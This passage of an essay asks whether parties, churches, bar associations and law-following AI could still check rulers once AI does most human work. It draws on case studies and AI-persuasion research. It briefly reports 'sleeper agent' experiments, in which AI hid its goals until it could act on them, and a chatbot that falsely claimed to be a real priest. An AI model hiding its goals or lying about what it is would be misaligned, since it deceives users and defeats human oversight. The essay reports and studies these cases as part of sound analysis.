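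The most serious doubt about the design is whether it would bind anyone who controls the AI's training. A ruler whose AI refuses an order could demand a new version that complies. Developers may also fail to make the AI obey the law, or someone may secretly train it to be loyal to something else. Davidson and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", AI systems that concealed their goals until they had a chance to act on them. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) therefore separates the proposal's technical feasibility from its legal foundations.

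Rulers can also replace disobedient people, as the purges Chenoweth describes show, but replacing an officer corps takes time and creates enemies. If every AI agent in a government runs on the same model, one change to that model could stop them all from refusing orders. Until then, uniformity has an advantage, because every copy would refuse the same order without having to coordinate as soldiers do.

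Law-following AI therefore seems most useful where several institutions can still check one another. A legislature could require it, an independent body could test it, and suppliers could keep control of the training. This would make it harder to move gradually into illegality and would give opponents early warning. It would do much less against a ruler who already controlled the legislature, the testers and the company. Even supporters have not settled the details. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) is not meant to present a consensus.

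### The people machines would still need

Machines need people to operate, repair and supply them, and these people could refuse to cooperate. In the early 2010s, the US Air Force needed roughly 170 people to keep a single patrol of Predator drones flying around the clock. Many of these people were analysts who studied the video, a job AI can increasingly do, but mechanics would be harder to replace.

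Whether mechanics could stop a crackdown by refusing to work depends partly on how long it lasts. The confrontation at the Manila camps took four days. A well-maintained drone fleet could fly for that long without mechanics, so their refusal might take effect too late to save a crowd. It would matter more to a ruler trying to hold a hostile country for years. A foreign supplier of chips, spare parts or remotely hosted AI might have more immediate leverage if it could switch something off. Washington used similar leverage when it threatened to end Marcos's aid.

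Officials who resign or lose their jobs to software can also testify about what they saw. They may know who ordered an AI system to ignore a law, or where the government keeps its records. Their testimony would constrain the government during the transition, when many former officials would still remember how the system was built. This constraint would weaken as machines did more of the work from the start. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI could develop weapons without any human staff who might expose the project.

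Witnesses also need somebody to act on what they say. When computer operators walked out of the Philippine vote count, the country had half a million trained election monitors, a church with its own radio station and an opposition ready to march. Without organizations like these, the operators might have lost their jobs without changing anything.

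## Political parties that become one leader's vehicle

An opposition party has an obvious reason to resist a government that wants to ban it. A ruling party's position is less straightforward, because the person best placed to break the constitution is usually its own leader. If the party's senior members refuse to help, the leader will struggle to pass laws, fill posts and win the next election. Leaders have needed parties partly because campaigns take a lot of work, and AI can now do some of that work.

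### How a party restrains its leader

An established party decides who may run under its name. It also has donors and volunteers, and it can hand out jobs. Its senior figures expect to be in politics after the current leader leaves. The political scientist Frantz (2024), in *Why Trump’s control of the Republican Party is bad for democracy*, adds that ordinary parties choose new leaders at regular intervals. An ambitious rival can therefore gain by keeping the party popular and waiting.

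In 2019, Boris Johnson won the British Conservatives their largest majority in more than thirty years. In July 2022, after scandals that included parties held during COVID-19 lockdowns, more than fifty ministers and aides resigned within about two days. Johnson could not replace them fast enough and announced that he would resign. In the interview *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies’ Latest Threat* (Kempf, 2026), Frantz argues that such a revolt also informs voters, because most people have no time to study constitutional questions and take their cues from politicians on their own side.

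A *personalist party* exists mainly to serve one leader's career and cannot discipline that leader. An established party can become one without the use of AI, as happened in Hungary and Turkey. According to CNAS's *Democracy under Threat* (2023), Viktor Orbán changed the constitution of his party, Fidesz, between 2002 and 2010 so that he controlled the choice of local leaders and every parliamentary candidate. He then won a majority large enough to rewrite Hungary's constitution. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan replaced his party's veterans with loyalists before he moved power from parliament to the presidency in 2018.

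A personalist ruling party may still defend its own right to exist, but it is unlikely to defend anyone else's rights against its leader. So a clause protecting parties could work for the ruling party while its leader dismantles the others.

### The evidence on personalist parties

*Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) scores the elected leaders of the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020 on ten items. Eight concern the leader's history before taking office, such as whether they created the party that backed them and how long they had belonged to it. The other two are expert judgments of how far the party serves one person's will and whether the government portrays its leader as extraordinary. Relying mostly on history from before the leader took office avoids the circularity of experts calling a leader personalist because he has already damaged democracy.

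The most informative items were the leader's experience in the party and whether the leader had founded it. In the raw data, democracies led by a party's founder had a 7.6 percent chance of serious erosion in a given year, compared with 2.4 percent under leaders chosen by an existing party. Serious erosion means a fall of at least a tenth in a country's democracy score since the leader took over. The yearly chance of collapse was 3.1 percent under founders and 0.9 percent under the others.

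Some of that gap arises because founders tend to win in young democracies with weak parties. After adjusting for this and comparing each country with itself over time, Frantz and colleagues still found that the yearly risk of erosion rose from just over 1 percent at low levels of personalism to about 2.2 percent at high levels. The 91 recorded instances of erosion involve only 27 leaders, so a few unusual cases could strongly affect the result. Voters may also turn to outsiders because their democracy is already failing in ways the scores don't capture.

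The proposed explanation is a collective action problem inside the party. Politicians who have worked together for twenty years can plan a revolt with some confidence that the others will join. Family and friends picked by the leader have no such history, and most would lose their careers if he lost power. Frantz thinks the danger is greatest when the party also holds a majority in the legislature.

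Klašnja, Hollyer and Titiunik (2023) put more weight on charisma. In their account, even a party that was once strong becomes less able to punish its leader when it relies on that leader's personal appeal to win. If parties give in for this reason, AI that makes campaign work cheaper would change little unless it also helped them win with a less charismatic leader.

Frantz and colleagues also report that digital tools are helping personalism to spread, but they measured digital repression, meaning governments' monitoring, filtering and shutting down of online speech. Democracies with more of it had more personalist leadership the following year. This is not direct evidence about AI in campaigns, because the study did not test whether cheap ways of reaching voters weaken parties. In the interview with Kempf, Frantz offers a hunch that they do. She says candidates once needed a party's local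 branches to win a national election, and social media let them bypass the branches. Her example is Nayib Bukele of El Salvador, who built a following online and then created a party to run for president.

### Parties were losing members long before AI

In *Ruling the Void* (2013), the political scientist Peter Mair described how European parties lost their members. In long-established European democracies, party members fell from roughly 10 percent of the electorate in 1980 to under 6 percent by the late 1990s. Britain's Conservatives had nearly 3 million members in the early 1950s and about 132,000 in 2024. Mair thought party leaders had moved closer to the state, which increasingly funded their parties, and away from the society they were supposed to represent.

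Daniel Schlozman and Sam Rosenfeld argue in *The Hollow Parties* (2024) that American parties raise huge sums and have fiercely loyal voters, but have little control over who runs or what their candidates do. Donors, media figures and outside groups now do much of what local parties used to do. Donald Trump won the Republican nomination in 2016 although most of the party's senior figures had preferred someone else.

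AI therefore can't be the cause of the decline. In some countries it may also have little left to remove, because a party that has already lost its members and its control of nominations has little power to restrain its leader. AI could have a larger effect where party branches still matter.

### What campaigns now give to AI

Pollsters and party research departments have had some influence because candidates needed them to find out what voters thought. By April 2026, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republican campaigns were using Aaru, a system that creates simulated voters and polls them. It is faster and cheaper than a real poll. Republicans who have used it praise its picture of the electorate, but customers' praise is weak evidence of accuracy. A candidate who trusts it needs the party's own research less and has less reason to listen when the party's pollster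 brings bad news.

Writing and advertising have changed more visibly. In January 2026 Ken Paxton, who was challenging Senator John Cornyn of Texas for the Republican nomination, released a fabricated video of Cornyn dancing with a Democrat. Deseret News (2026) reported that fully AI-made advertisements were becoming the norm within months. Because a challenger no longer needs an expensive studio, consultants and production companies lose business, and a party loses one way of protecting its incumbents. But the party can use the same tools, and the Republicans' Senate campaign committee made more than half a dozen AI advertisements.

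Canvassing matters most for the party's ordinary members because it is the work they do. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, describes companies whose chatbots take over once a voter replies to a campaign's text message. The head of one company calls his product "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". Another firm, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million messages by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. A volunteer who held ten conversations an evening would need 2,000 to 3,000 evenings to hold as many.

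Volunteers who dislike what a candidate is doing can stay at home, much as workers can strike. A chatbot will keep working as long as its supplier is willing to sell it. Candidates who never had many volunteers may gain the most from using chatbots instead. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running an uphill race in West Virginia, told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he was personally "pretty against AI", but his campaign used it to text voters.

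The Republican Senate committee used AI to find new small donors. A candidate who can do this without the party depends less on its treasurer and on wealthy people who collect checks from their friends. A party would struggle to use small donors to restrain a candidate, because thousands of strangers can't easily agree to stop giving. Large donors remain important, though, and WYSU (2026) reported that groups tied to the AI industry were putting large sums into the midterms.

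Parties also supply people who know how to write laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance and learned only afterward that ChatGPT had written it. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman expects AI to draft citizens' ballot initiatives and organize signature collection, which would let a well-funded group bypass parties. His main example is an imagined campaign in 2029. Competent AI could let a leader keep fewer policy experts, but it could also let a new legislator challenge a bill without waiting for the party's staff to explain it. People can also use AI to flood legislators with messages that look like letters from voters, which makes it harder for party members to show what they want.

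Two of a party's main controls over its leader, nominations and legislative votes, depend less on labor. A party that legally controls its nominations can refuse one to a candidate however much AI help the candidate has. Its legislators can vote down a bill or remove a prime minister where the rules allow it. AI weakens these controls indirectly by making it easier for a leader to threaten to leave and start a new party. Dissidents can make the same threat, so a leader with cheap campaign tools might still have to bargain with colleagues who have them too.

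The November 2026 midterms don't show that AI has made party work obsolete. Axios found that Democrats were slower than Republicans to adopt AI, but they did well in the election. Greenwood (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed a manager who credits canvassing, though the manager's company sells software to Democratic campaigns. The president's party also usually loses ground in midterms, whatever tools it uses.

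### How well chatbots persuade

If chatbots could persuade voters better than people can, candidates would have a much stronger reason to do without volunteers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested AI persuasion on 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models and rated their agreement with a position before and after. Compared with a control group, models told to offer facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, and models told only to be persuasive moved it by 8.3. About 40 percent of one model's effect remained a month later.

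Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Picking the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies worked better. It made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then a leading model. A party therefore could not keep persuasive AI from a rebellious candidate by controlling access to the best models. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

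Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that favored one of the two leading candidates in a real election. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier research found for video advertisements. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland shifted by around 10 points. About a third of the shift persisted weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

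AI is not more persuasive in every comparison. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues and found practically no difference in persuasion. Advertisements are also much easier to show to people who do not want to talk about politics.

Later experiments used stronger human opponents. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After coaching, which included practice against the AI, the debaters trailed by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, its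 lead disappeared. The AI seems to have won by supplying more information faster. It would presumably lose that advantage in doorstep canvassing, because people can speak about as fast as others can listen.

In the same study, AI raised more than three times as much for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did, again in text conversations.

Parties need people to act as well as agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already sympathized with the cause. Local branches exist to get sympathizers to act, so this result is more worrying for party members than findings that AI can change minds. However,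 signing a petition is easy, so these results may be a poor guide to whether AI can get someone to attend a risky protest.

The researchers in all of these experiments paid people to take part, which gave them an audience that real campaigns lack. In the election experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Vector Political's figures imply about one conversation for every hundred messages. If one in twenty of those conversations changed a vote, which is probably generous, that would be 1,000 to 1,500 votes across all of the firm's clients. Voters may also resent being contacted by AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine hearing from either a human campaigner or a chatbot, and reports a penalty for using AI.

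AI can probably replace many of the text conversations that volunteers have with voters, but a campaign still has to get voters to answer. A neighbor who knocks on the door may be better at that than an AI, even if the AI is much better at debating.

### New parties and their members

Cheap campaign work can also help people whom the established parties ignore. Takahiro Anno, a Japanese AI engineer and novelist, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 without a major party's backing. An AI avatar answered thousands of voters' questions about his platform, and he came fifth of 56 candidates. In May 2025 he founded a party, Team Mirai, and won a seat in the upper house that July. In February 2026 the party won 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house.

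This is the best existing example of a new party competing with AI's help, but AI was only part of the reason for its success. Japan fills some of its seats by proportional representation, which lets a small party win seats without coming first anywhere, and it gives public money to parties that pass a modest threshold. Anno's own expertise also appealed to voters. Some American challengers won in 2026 without much money or party help, and there is no sign that AI was the reason. *The Democrats Who Weren't Supposed to Win* (Sifry, 2026) describes Lakesha Womack, who had spent only $55,000 by mid-October and won a House seat in rural North Carolina against an incumbent who had spent nearly $2 million. She still ran as the Democratic nominee, and the party's name on the ballot presumably helped her a great deal.

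Team Mirai's founder, Anno, leads the party, which is the warning sign that Frantz and colleagues tell people to look for. Nothing suggests that Anno wants to undermine democracy, and most founders in their data did not. The party invites the public to propose changes to its platform online, which lets people influence policy but doesn't necessarily let them remove the leader. Its lower-house members also won their seats from party lists, so whoever draws up the lists has a lot of power over their careers.

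Members can resist a leader if they elect the leadership, choose candidates locally or pay dues that the party depends on. Older parties often gave members such powers partly because they needed the members' labor. A party that uses chatbots for that work from the start has less reason to offer these powers, and members who join later would have little to bargain with. The founders could still write the powers into the party's rules at the start, when they are looking for supporters. A law could also require every party that takes public money to grant them.

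AI can also keep a founder at the center of his party when he would otherwise have had to step aside. Before Pakistan's 2024 election, former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison and his party, the PTI, could not use its symbol on the ballot. The party released speeches in an AI copy of his voice, and candidates it backed won more seats than any other group. The technology helped an organized group withstand repression, but it also reduced the pressure on the party to find a new leader.

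### Myanmar's National League for Democracy

Chilton and Versteeg's case study on parties is set in Myanmar, where the National League for Democracy (NLD) competed for years under rules written by the army. Aung San Suu Kyi and others founded the party in 1988. It won about 80 percent of the seats in the 1990 election, but the generals kept power, jailed many NLD members and held Suu Kyi under house arrest for much of the next two decades.

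The army's 2008 constitution allowed parties but reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for serving officers. Since amendments needed more than three quarters of the votes, the army could block any change. The army also kept control of the defense, police and border ministries. A clause about foreign relatives barred Suu Kyi from the presidency.

The NLD boycotted the 2010 election, then registered again and won 43 of the 44 seats it contested in the 2012 by-elections. In 2015 it won a majority of the whole parliament despite the seats reserved for the army. It could not remove the clause that barred Suu Kyi from the presidency, so it passed an ordinary law creating a new office for her, state counsellor, from which she led the government. The party had gained much of the power that the army's constitution was meant to deny it. When it tried to reduce the army's share of seats in 2020,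 the officers in parliament voted the proposal down.

The NLD depended heavily on one leader. Suu Kyi said before the 2015 election that she would be above the president, and she prepared no obvious successor. Yet when the army seized power on February 1, 2021, after the party had won again by an even larger margin, the party kept acting despite the arrest of its leaders. Elected lawmakers formed a committee within days and later helped set up a rival government. Doctors, teachers, railway staff and bank employees went on strike in huge numbers. A party can evidently depend heavily on one person and still have members who resist, at least when the threat comes from outside and the leader is on their side. Suu Kyi never tried to cancel an election herself, which would have been a harder test of whether members would resist.

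The party's organization did not protect its legal rights. Soldiers killed protesters, and in 2022 the junta executed a former NLD lawmaker, Phyo Zeya Thaw. In March 2023 the junta's election commission dissolved the NLD for refusing to register under a new law. The junta held elections without the NLD in December 2025 and January 2026, and the party allied with the army won.

Myanmar's experience suggests that party organization can win a great deal while the army tolerates elections, but much less once the army stops tolerating them. The strikes after the coup did enormous damage, so L was large, but the generals evidently thought they would lose more by giving way. But they still needed people. In February 2024, after heavy losses to armed resistance groups, the junta began to enforce a conscription law, and thousands of young people fled the country to avoid serving.

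## Churches and other religious bodies

Myanmar's generals could cripple the National League for Democracy by dissolving it, because a party has little to do without elections, which the generals ran. A congregation can keep meeting without elections, and it may keep its members even when AI does most of the work. It is much less certain that the congregation would use those members to restrain a ruler.

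### Where their independence comes from

*Autonomy* means an organization's ability to fund itself, choose its leaders and act without the government's permission. *Negotiating Religion and the State in Contemporary Russia and China* (Koesel 2015) explains why religious bodies tend to worry autocrats. These bodies have places to meet, regular donors, devoted followers and charismatic leaders, and their networks reach across social divides and often across borders. Their leaders also claim an authority above any ruler's. Most modern autocrats justify their rule by pointing to stability and economic growth, so a recession can weaken their claim to obedience without weakening that of religious leaders.

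These resources help churches in a confrontation with the government. A church is harder to defund than a charity that depends on a government grant, because the government can't easily stop people from putting cash in a collection plate. Forbidding Sunday Mass would anger people who have no interest in politics and might tolerate a ban on demonstrations. A ruler who didn't appoint the bishop can't simply dismiss him. If the police arrest every Catholic bishop in the country, the pope can still speak for them and name their successors.

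Many religious bodies have much less independence than this. Koesel describes a mosque on the outskirts of Shanghai that was badly damaged in the Cultural Revolution. The local government helped with repairs, and in return the mosque gave up part of its space for a museum. Its status as a protected "cultural relic" brought an annual stipend. The mosque also recovered some confiscated property, which its leaders developed commercially on official advice, and the rents now pay for religious projects across the city. Koesel presents this as a bargain that suited both sides, which seems fair. But a mosque that criticized the government would risk losing the stipend, and perhaps the rents.

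The same local government helped build a temple to the goddess Mazu, although her cult is not one of China's five recognized religions and she had few worshippers in the city. Officials hoped the temple would attract investors from Taiwan, where Mazu is popular. They registered it as a "cultural palace" and played chanting over loudspeakers. Koesel (2017) argues in *Religion and the Regime* that deals like this can create local pockets of religious freedom in a repressive country. The freedom presumably lasts only while officials want the investment. Such partnerships are common in both China and Russia, according to Koesel, so a religious body that openly opposes an autocrat is probably the exception.

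A church also needs public standing if attacking it is to hurt the government politically. In *Weapons of the Meek*, Grzymala-Busse calls this *moral authority*, meaning a popular belief that the church represents the national interest. Churches have it where people have come to see their religion and their nation as nearly the same thing. When unrest threatens a government, such a church can help calm the public and ask for a say in policy in return. Grzymala-Busse studied democracies and found that churches there influenced policy most through quiet access to ministries and parliamentary committees. Open alliances with parties were less effective and lost churches some of their moral authority, because people began to see the churches as ordinary politicians.

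### The Catholic Church in communist Poland

Before the Second World War, fewer than two thirds of Poland's citizens were ethnically Polish and Catholic. The church had often sided with the Prussian and Austrian authorities when those empires ruled Polish land, and independence in 1918 brought a wave of hostility to the clergy. Grzymala-Busse and Slater argue in *Making Godly Nations* that the church became the nation's defender only after genocide and mass expulsions had left the population almost entirely Catholic and a Soviet-backed government that most Poles regarded as foreign had attacked the church.

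From the late 1940s Poland's communists censored church publications, nationalized hospitals, seized property and took over Caritas, the Catholic charity network. They also imprisoned the head of the church, Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński. But priests kept teaching the catechism informally and running student ministries, and the persecution raised the church's credibility because the public disliked the persecutors. The government came to need the church during periods of unrest. In 1956, 1970 and 1976 it granted the church privileges in the hope of restoring calm, then took them back when the danger had passed.

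Poland's Catholic bishops opposed the communist government cautiously. For years they mainly defended the church, and they distrusted left-leaning dissidents, including the Committee to Defend Workers, founded in 1976. They spoke out more forcefully for human rights in the 1970s. When the Polish-born Pope John Paul II visited Poland in 1979, the enormous crowds who came could see how many others shared their views.

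When Polish shipyard workers went on strike in August 1980, they fixed a cross, a picture of the Virgin Mary and a photograph of the pope to the gates. Solidarity, the independent union that grew out of the strikes, reached ten million members, nearly half of the adult population. The church mediated between the union and the government and kept urging moderation. After the military crackdown on Solidarity in December 1981, churches sheltered dissidents and gave the opposition somewhere to meet. In 1984 secret police officers murdered Jerzy Popiełuszko, a priest whose sermons supported the banned union. Hundreds of thousands attended his funeral.

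In the earlier inequality, the church mainly raised p, the chance that people would act together, while much of L came from the workers who shut down the shipyards and factories. With advanced AI, a church might still be able to fill the streets, but the strikers beside it might have no production left to stop. Other conditions also helped the Polish opposition, including the government's heavy foreign debt and, by 1989, a Soviet leader who was unwilling to send troops.

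### Russia's favored church and its banned minorities

Article 28 of the Russian constitution protects the right to profess any religion, alone or with others, or to profess none (Antonov 2018, *Religious Beliefs and the Limits of Their Accommodation in Russia*). According to Linos's summary of Chilton and Versteeg's case study, the Russian Orthodox Church did not have to assert its rights for many years because it was too powerful for Vladimir Putin to challenge, even as he sought total control of the state.

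Another plausible explanation is that Putin had little reason to challenge a church that supported him, and it is hard to tell how strong an organization is when it never fights the government. In February 2012 the church's leader, Patriarch Kirill, called the Putin era a miracle of God. ICLRS's *The Deep Constitution of Russia and the Russian Orthodox Church* describes a relationship in which the state gets an answer to criticism of its human rights record and the church gains prestige as a guardian of traditional values. Bennett (2017), in *The Challenge of Religious Liberty in Russia*, reports growing pressure on people within the church to conform.

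Small faiths have had a very different experience under the same constitution. The preamble to a 1997 law on religion gives the Orthodox Church a "special role" and also mentions Islam, Buddhism and Judaism, according to *Russian Federation Constitutional Court Decisions on Russia's 1997 Law*. Other faiths did not receive that recognition. In April 2017 Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses' organization as "extremist" and ordered the seizure of its property. Phillips (2020) quotes a Witness named Filatov, who told the court that sentenced him, "I am being convicted for the fact that I am a Christian". The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the ban in June 2022, but Russia had already left the Council of Europe and ignored the judgment. In March 2024, Forum 18's *RUSSIA* (2024) still reported prosecutions and jailings of Witnesses and of Muslims who meet to study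 the theologian Said Nursi's writings.

Jehovah's Witnesses in Russia had nearly everything on Koesel's list. They met every week, funded themselves, chose their own leaders and had a headquarters in New York State. But they had only about 175,000 followers in a country of more than 140 million, and they refuse on principle to take part in politics, so the government lost very little by banning them. Their autonomy did not deter the ban, but it let them keep meeting in secret afterward.

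Chilton and Versteeg, in *Freedom of Religion*, are somewhat more optimistic about Russia. They describe religious groups using the constitution to soften the worst effects of proposed restrictions, though they also stress the difference between majority and minority faiths. The constitution may have helped groups bargain over a draft law, but it did not save a group that the government had decided to destroy.

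### Nicaragua's campaign against the Catholic Church

The Catholic Church in Nicaragua had far more followers and public standing than the Witnesses had in Russia, but the government still attacked it. During mass protests in 2018, police and armed government supporters killed more than 300 people. Priests sheltered protesters in churches while the bishops mediated talks between the government and the opposition. President Daniel Ortega accused the bishops of joining a coup plot.

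His government then attacked the sources of the church's independence. In 2022 it expelled the Vatican's ambassador and the nuns of Mother Teresa's order, closed Catholic radio stations and detained Rolando Álvarez, the bishop of Matagalpa and a prominent critic. In February 2023 Álvarez refused to board a plane taking 222 political prisoners into exile in the United States. The next day a court sentenced him to more than 26 years in prison. That year the government also froze church bank accounts and confiscated a Jesuit university. In January 2024 it sent Álvarez to Rome with 18 other churchmen, and in August it ended the tax exemption for church income.

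In November 2024, Nicaragua's government expelled Carlos Herrera, the president of the bishops' conference, after he complained that a mayor was playing loud music outside his cathedral during Mass. A constitutional revision in early 2025 made President Ortega's wife, Rosario Murillo, co-president and required religious organizations to remain free of foreign control. The Catholic Church would have difficulty meeting that requirement because the pope leads it from Rome.

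The Vatican's location outside Nicaragua helped the imprisoned clergy more than it helped the church there. The Vatican could receive the clergy in exile, which probably saved some of them from years in prison. But exile also suited Ortega, because a bishop sent to Rome could no longer preach in Matagalpa.

Ortega went further against the church than Poland's communists did in the 1970s and 1980s. One likely reason is that he had already crushed the protests and jailed his main election rivals, so he didn't need the bishops to calm anyone. The church also had no union of Solidarity's size beside it, and Nicaragua's large evangelical minority makes it harder for Catholic bishops to speak for the whole nation. The campaign didn't depend on AI, but it is a worrying precedent for an automated future because it shows how a ruler may treat a respected church once he has little use for its help.

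### Churches that side with the ruler

Churches have supported many autocrats. Catholic friars ran much of the Philippines for Spain for over three centuries, though the church later helped bring down Ferdinand Marcos in 1986. Spain's bishops backed Francisco Franco's side in the civil war and supported his dictatorship for most of his rule.

Religious bodies have also used their influence against other people's rights. In February 2012, members of the Russian punk group Pussy Riot performed a short "punk prayer" in a Moscow cathedral, asking the Virgin Mary to banish Putin. As Chilton and Versteeg recount, a court sentenced the main performers to two years in penal colonies, reasoning that they had violated Orthodox believers' right to worship. A 2013 law made acts meant to offend religious feelings punishable by up to three years in prison. When Russia decriminalized first offenses of domestic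 battery in 2017, church leaders defended the change as protecting the family. They later helped defeat a bill against domestic violence.

Poland's church also changed sides, in a sense. Hennig (2021), in *Polish Catholic Bishops, Nationalism and Liberal Democracy*, describes Catholic support for the Law and Justice party as well known. ECPS's *The Polish Exception* links the closeness of church and state to a very strict abortion law and the rejection of same-sex civil unions. The new protest groups in Chilton and Versteeg's Polish case study faced a Law and Justice government. They could not rely on the church, the strongest independent organization in the country, because much of it agreed with the government.

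Many Catholics did not want their church to influence politics. In the surveys Grzymala-Busse uses, 81 percent of Poles said religious organizations should not do so, yet she scores the Polish church's influence on policy at 7 out of 10, among the highest of the 29 cases she compares. A church can therefore be powerful without representing its members, so its power does not necessarily show that the public is powerful.

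This may help explain why the statistical result is weaker for religious freedom than for the other two organizational rights. Each country gets a single score for religious freedom each year. If a clause helps a majority church that was already safe and does little for a banned minority, the average effect will be small even if religious organizations are very good at protecting themselves.

### What AI would leave intact

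Churches' leverage could plausibly outlast labor's by a long time, because a bishop's influence doesn't depend on people having jobs. If machines ran every port in the country, a bishop could still tell Catholics gathered in church that the government had done wrong. A ruler who wanted to look pious would still want the bishop's blessing. Chilton and Versteeg cite the view that Putin began to stress traditional values partly to win back Orthodox support after the protests of 2012.

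However, much of a church's power over a ruler depends on people who have other kinds of power. The Polish church mattered to the government because strikers listened to it, and the Philippine church mattered in 1986 partly because soldiers did. If AI agents and machines did the jobs of such workers and soldiers, a bishop would have the same congregation, but fewer of its members could obstruct the government by refusing orders. Religious authority alone might restrain a ruler who cared about elections or his reputation, but probably not one like Ortega.

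Automation may also change how many people are religious. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, found that religion had declined faster in countries and American metropolitan areas with more exposure to robots and AI, even after adjusting for wealth and other technology. They suggest that people turn less to God when machines can solve the problems they used to pray about. Places that automate early differ from others in many ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But Grzymala-Busse summarizes an older theory that poverty and insecurity make people more religious because they seek comfort. If AI put many people out of work without making them secure, church attendance might rise.

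Churches could also gain by providing services that the state does not. Grzymala-Busse and Slater argue that the Philippine church built its authority largely by running schools and clinics that a weak state did not provide. If rulers lost their incentive to invest in people, as expected under the "intelligence curse" argument, churches might take over schooling and health care and earn the loyalty that comes with providing them. They would have less to do if a rich automated state gave everyone good AI tutors and doctors.

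### Money, surveillance and AI advisers

Religious donations mostly come out of people's incomes. The link is especially direct in Germany, where church members pay a church tax equal to 8 or 9 percent of their income tax, which the state usually collects. If wages collapsed, this revenue would too, unless other taxable income replaced those wages. Bodies with investments are better protected. The Church of England has an endowment of more than £10 billion, which might even grow if AI made companies more profitable. But a government can quickly freeze an endowment, just as Nicaragua's froze the Catholic Church's bank accounts, while it can't easily confiscate thousands of small cash gifts.

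Congregations are fairly easy to watch because they gather in the same building at the same time each week. In 2023, Christians in the Chinese province of Henan reported that they had to register on an app called Smart Religion, with their identity numbers and occupations, before they could attend services. The app doesn't need advanced AI, but AI makes its records much more useful to the police, who could search them for people who had also joined a strike or stopped attending an approved church. Faiths that can worship in private homes can avoid this surveillance more easily than those that need a priest and an altar.

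AI advisers are already popular. By September 2025 people had downloaded one app, Bible Chat, more than 30 million times. There is little evidence so far that such apps replace clergy, and some evidence that people trust machines less in this role. In *Exposure to robot preachers undermines religious commitment* (2023), Jackson and other colleagues studied visitors to a Buddhist temple in Kyoto and a Taoist temple in Singapore. People who heard a robot preach found it less credible than a human preacher and donated less. The robots were clumsy by today's standards, though, and a temple sermon is very different from a private conversation with an app late at night, when clergy are unavailable.

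Religious organizations have also had trouble giving software religious authority. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American group that explains Catholic teaching, released a chatbot called Father Justin, which appeared as a priest. It told users it was a real priest and reportedly approved of baptizing a baby in a sports drink. Within days the group removed the character's clerical collar and title.

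A church's power to resist a government depends more on attendance than on whether its clergy give better advice than an AI. A believer who gets all her guidance from an app may be as devout as before, but she no longer sees three hundred neighbors each week or learns which of them would join a march. The app's owner could also change its answers, and a government that had never managed to appoint the bishops might find it easier to pressure one company.

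Churches can lose their authority without any of this. The Irish Times' review of *Nations Under God* describes the fall of the Catholic Church in Ireland as dramatic and swift, and points to the 2015 referendum in which voters approved same-sex marriage against the Church's teaching. The Church had taken centuries to build its moral authority and had evidently lost much of it within a generation through its own conduct, above all by covering up the abuse of children.

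### *Magnifica Humanitas*

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, to protecting the human person in the time of AI. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) dates his signature to May 15, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. In that 1891 letter on the conditions of industrial workers, Pope Leo XIII defended their right to form associations and argued that the state had no general power to forbid them. By choosing the anniversary, Leo XIV connected AI to the church's earlier teaching on who should hold power in the factories.

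*Rerum Novarum* also shows what such a letter can achieve. It had no legal force, but it gave priests a reason to support unions. Over the following decades, Catholic unions and parties grew up in several European countries and did the bargaining. A letter about AI could have a similar effect if bishops and lay Catholics founded organizations in response. But the unions of the 1890s had leverage because employers needed their members' labor, and advanced AI might remove that need.

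The pope's influence over AI is also uneven. Many of the leading companies are in the United States, where Catholics are a large minority and politicians want their votes. The best open-weight models come from China, which has no diplomatic relations with the Holy See and has had a say in choosing its Catholic bishops under an agreement first signed in 2018.

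## Bar associations and the legal profession

When a government attacks unions, parties or churches, they often end up in court and need lawyers willing to oppose the government. Lawyers have their own organizations, called *bar associations*, which in some countries decide who may practice law. Bar associations have sometimes led resistance to a ruler, but AI can already do a lot of their members' work.

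### What a bar can do that a lawyer can't

Control of licenses gives the profession some power over the government's own lawyers. In 2024, courts in New York and Washington, D.C. disbarred Rudy Giuliani for false claims about the 2020 election that he made while working for Donald Trump. A ruler needs lawyers to draft and defend his orders, and those lawyers may hesitate if the work could end their careers.

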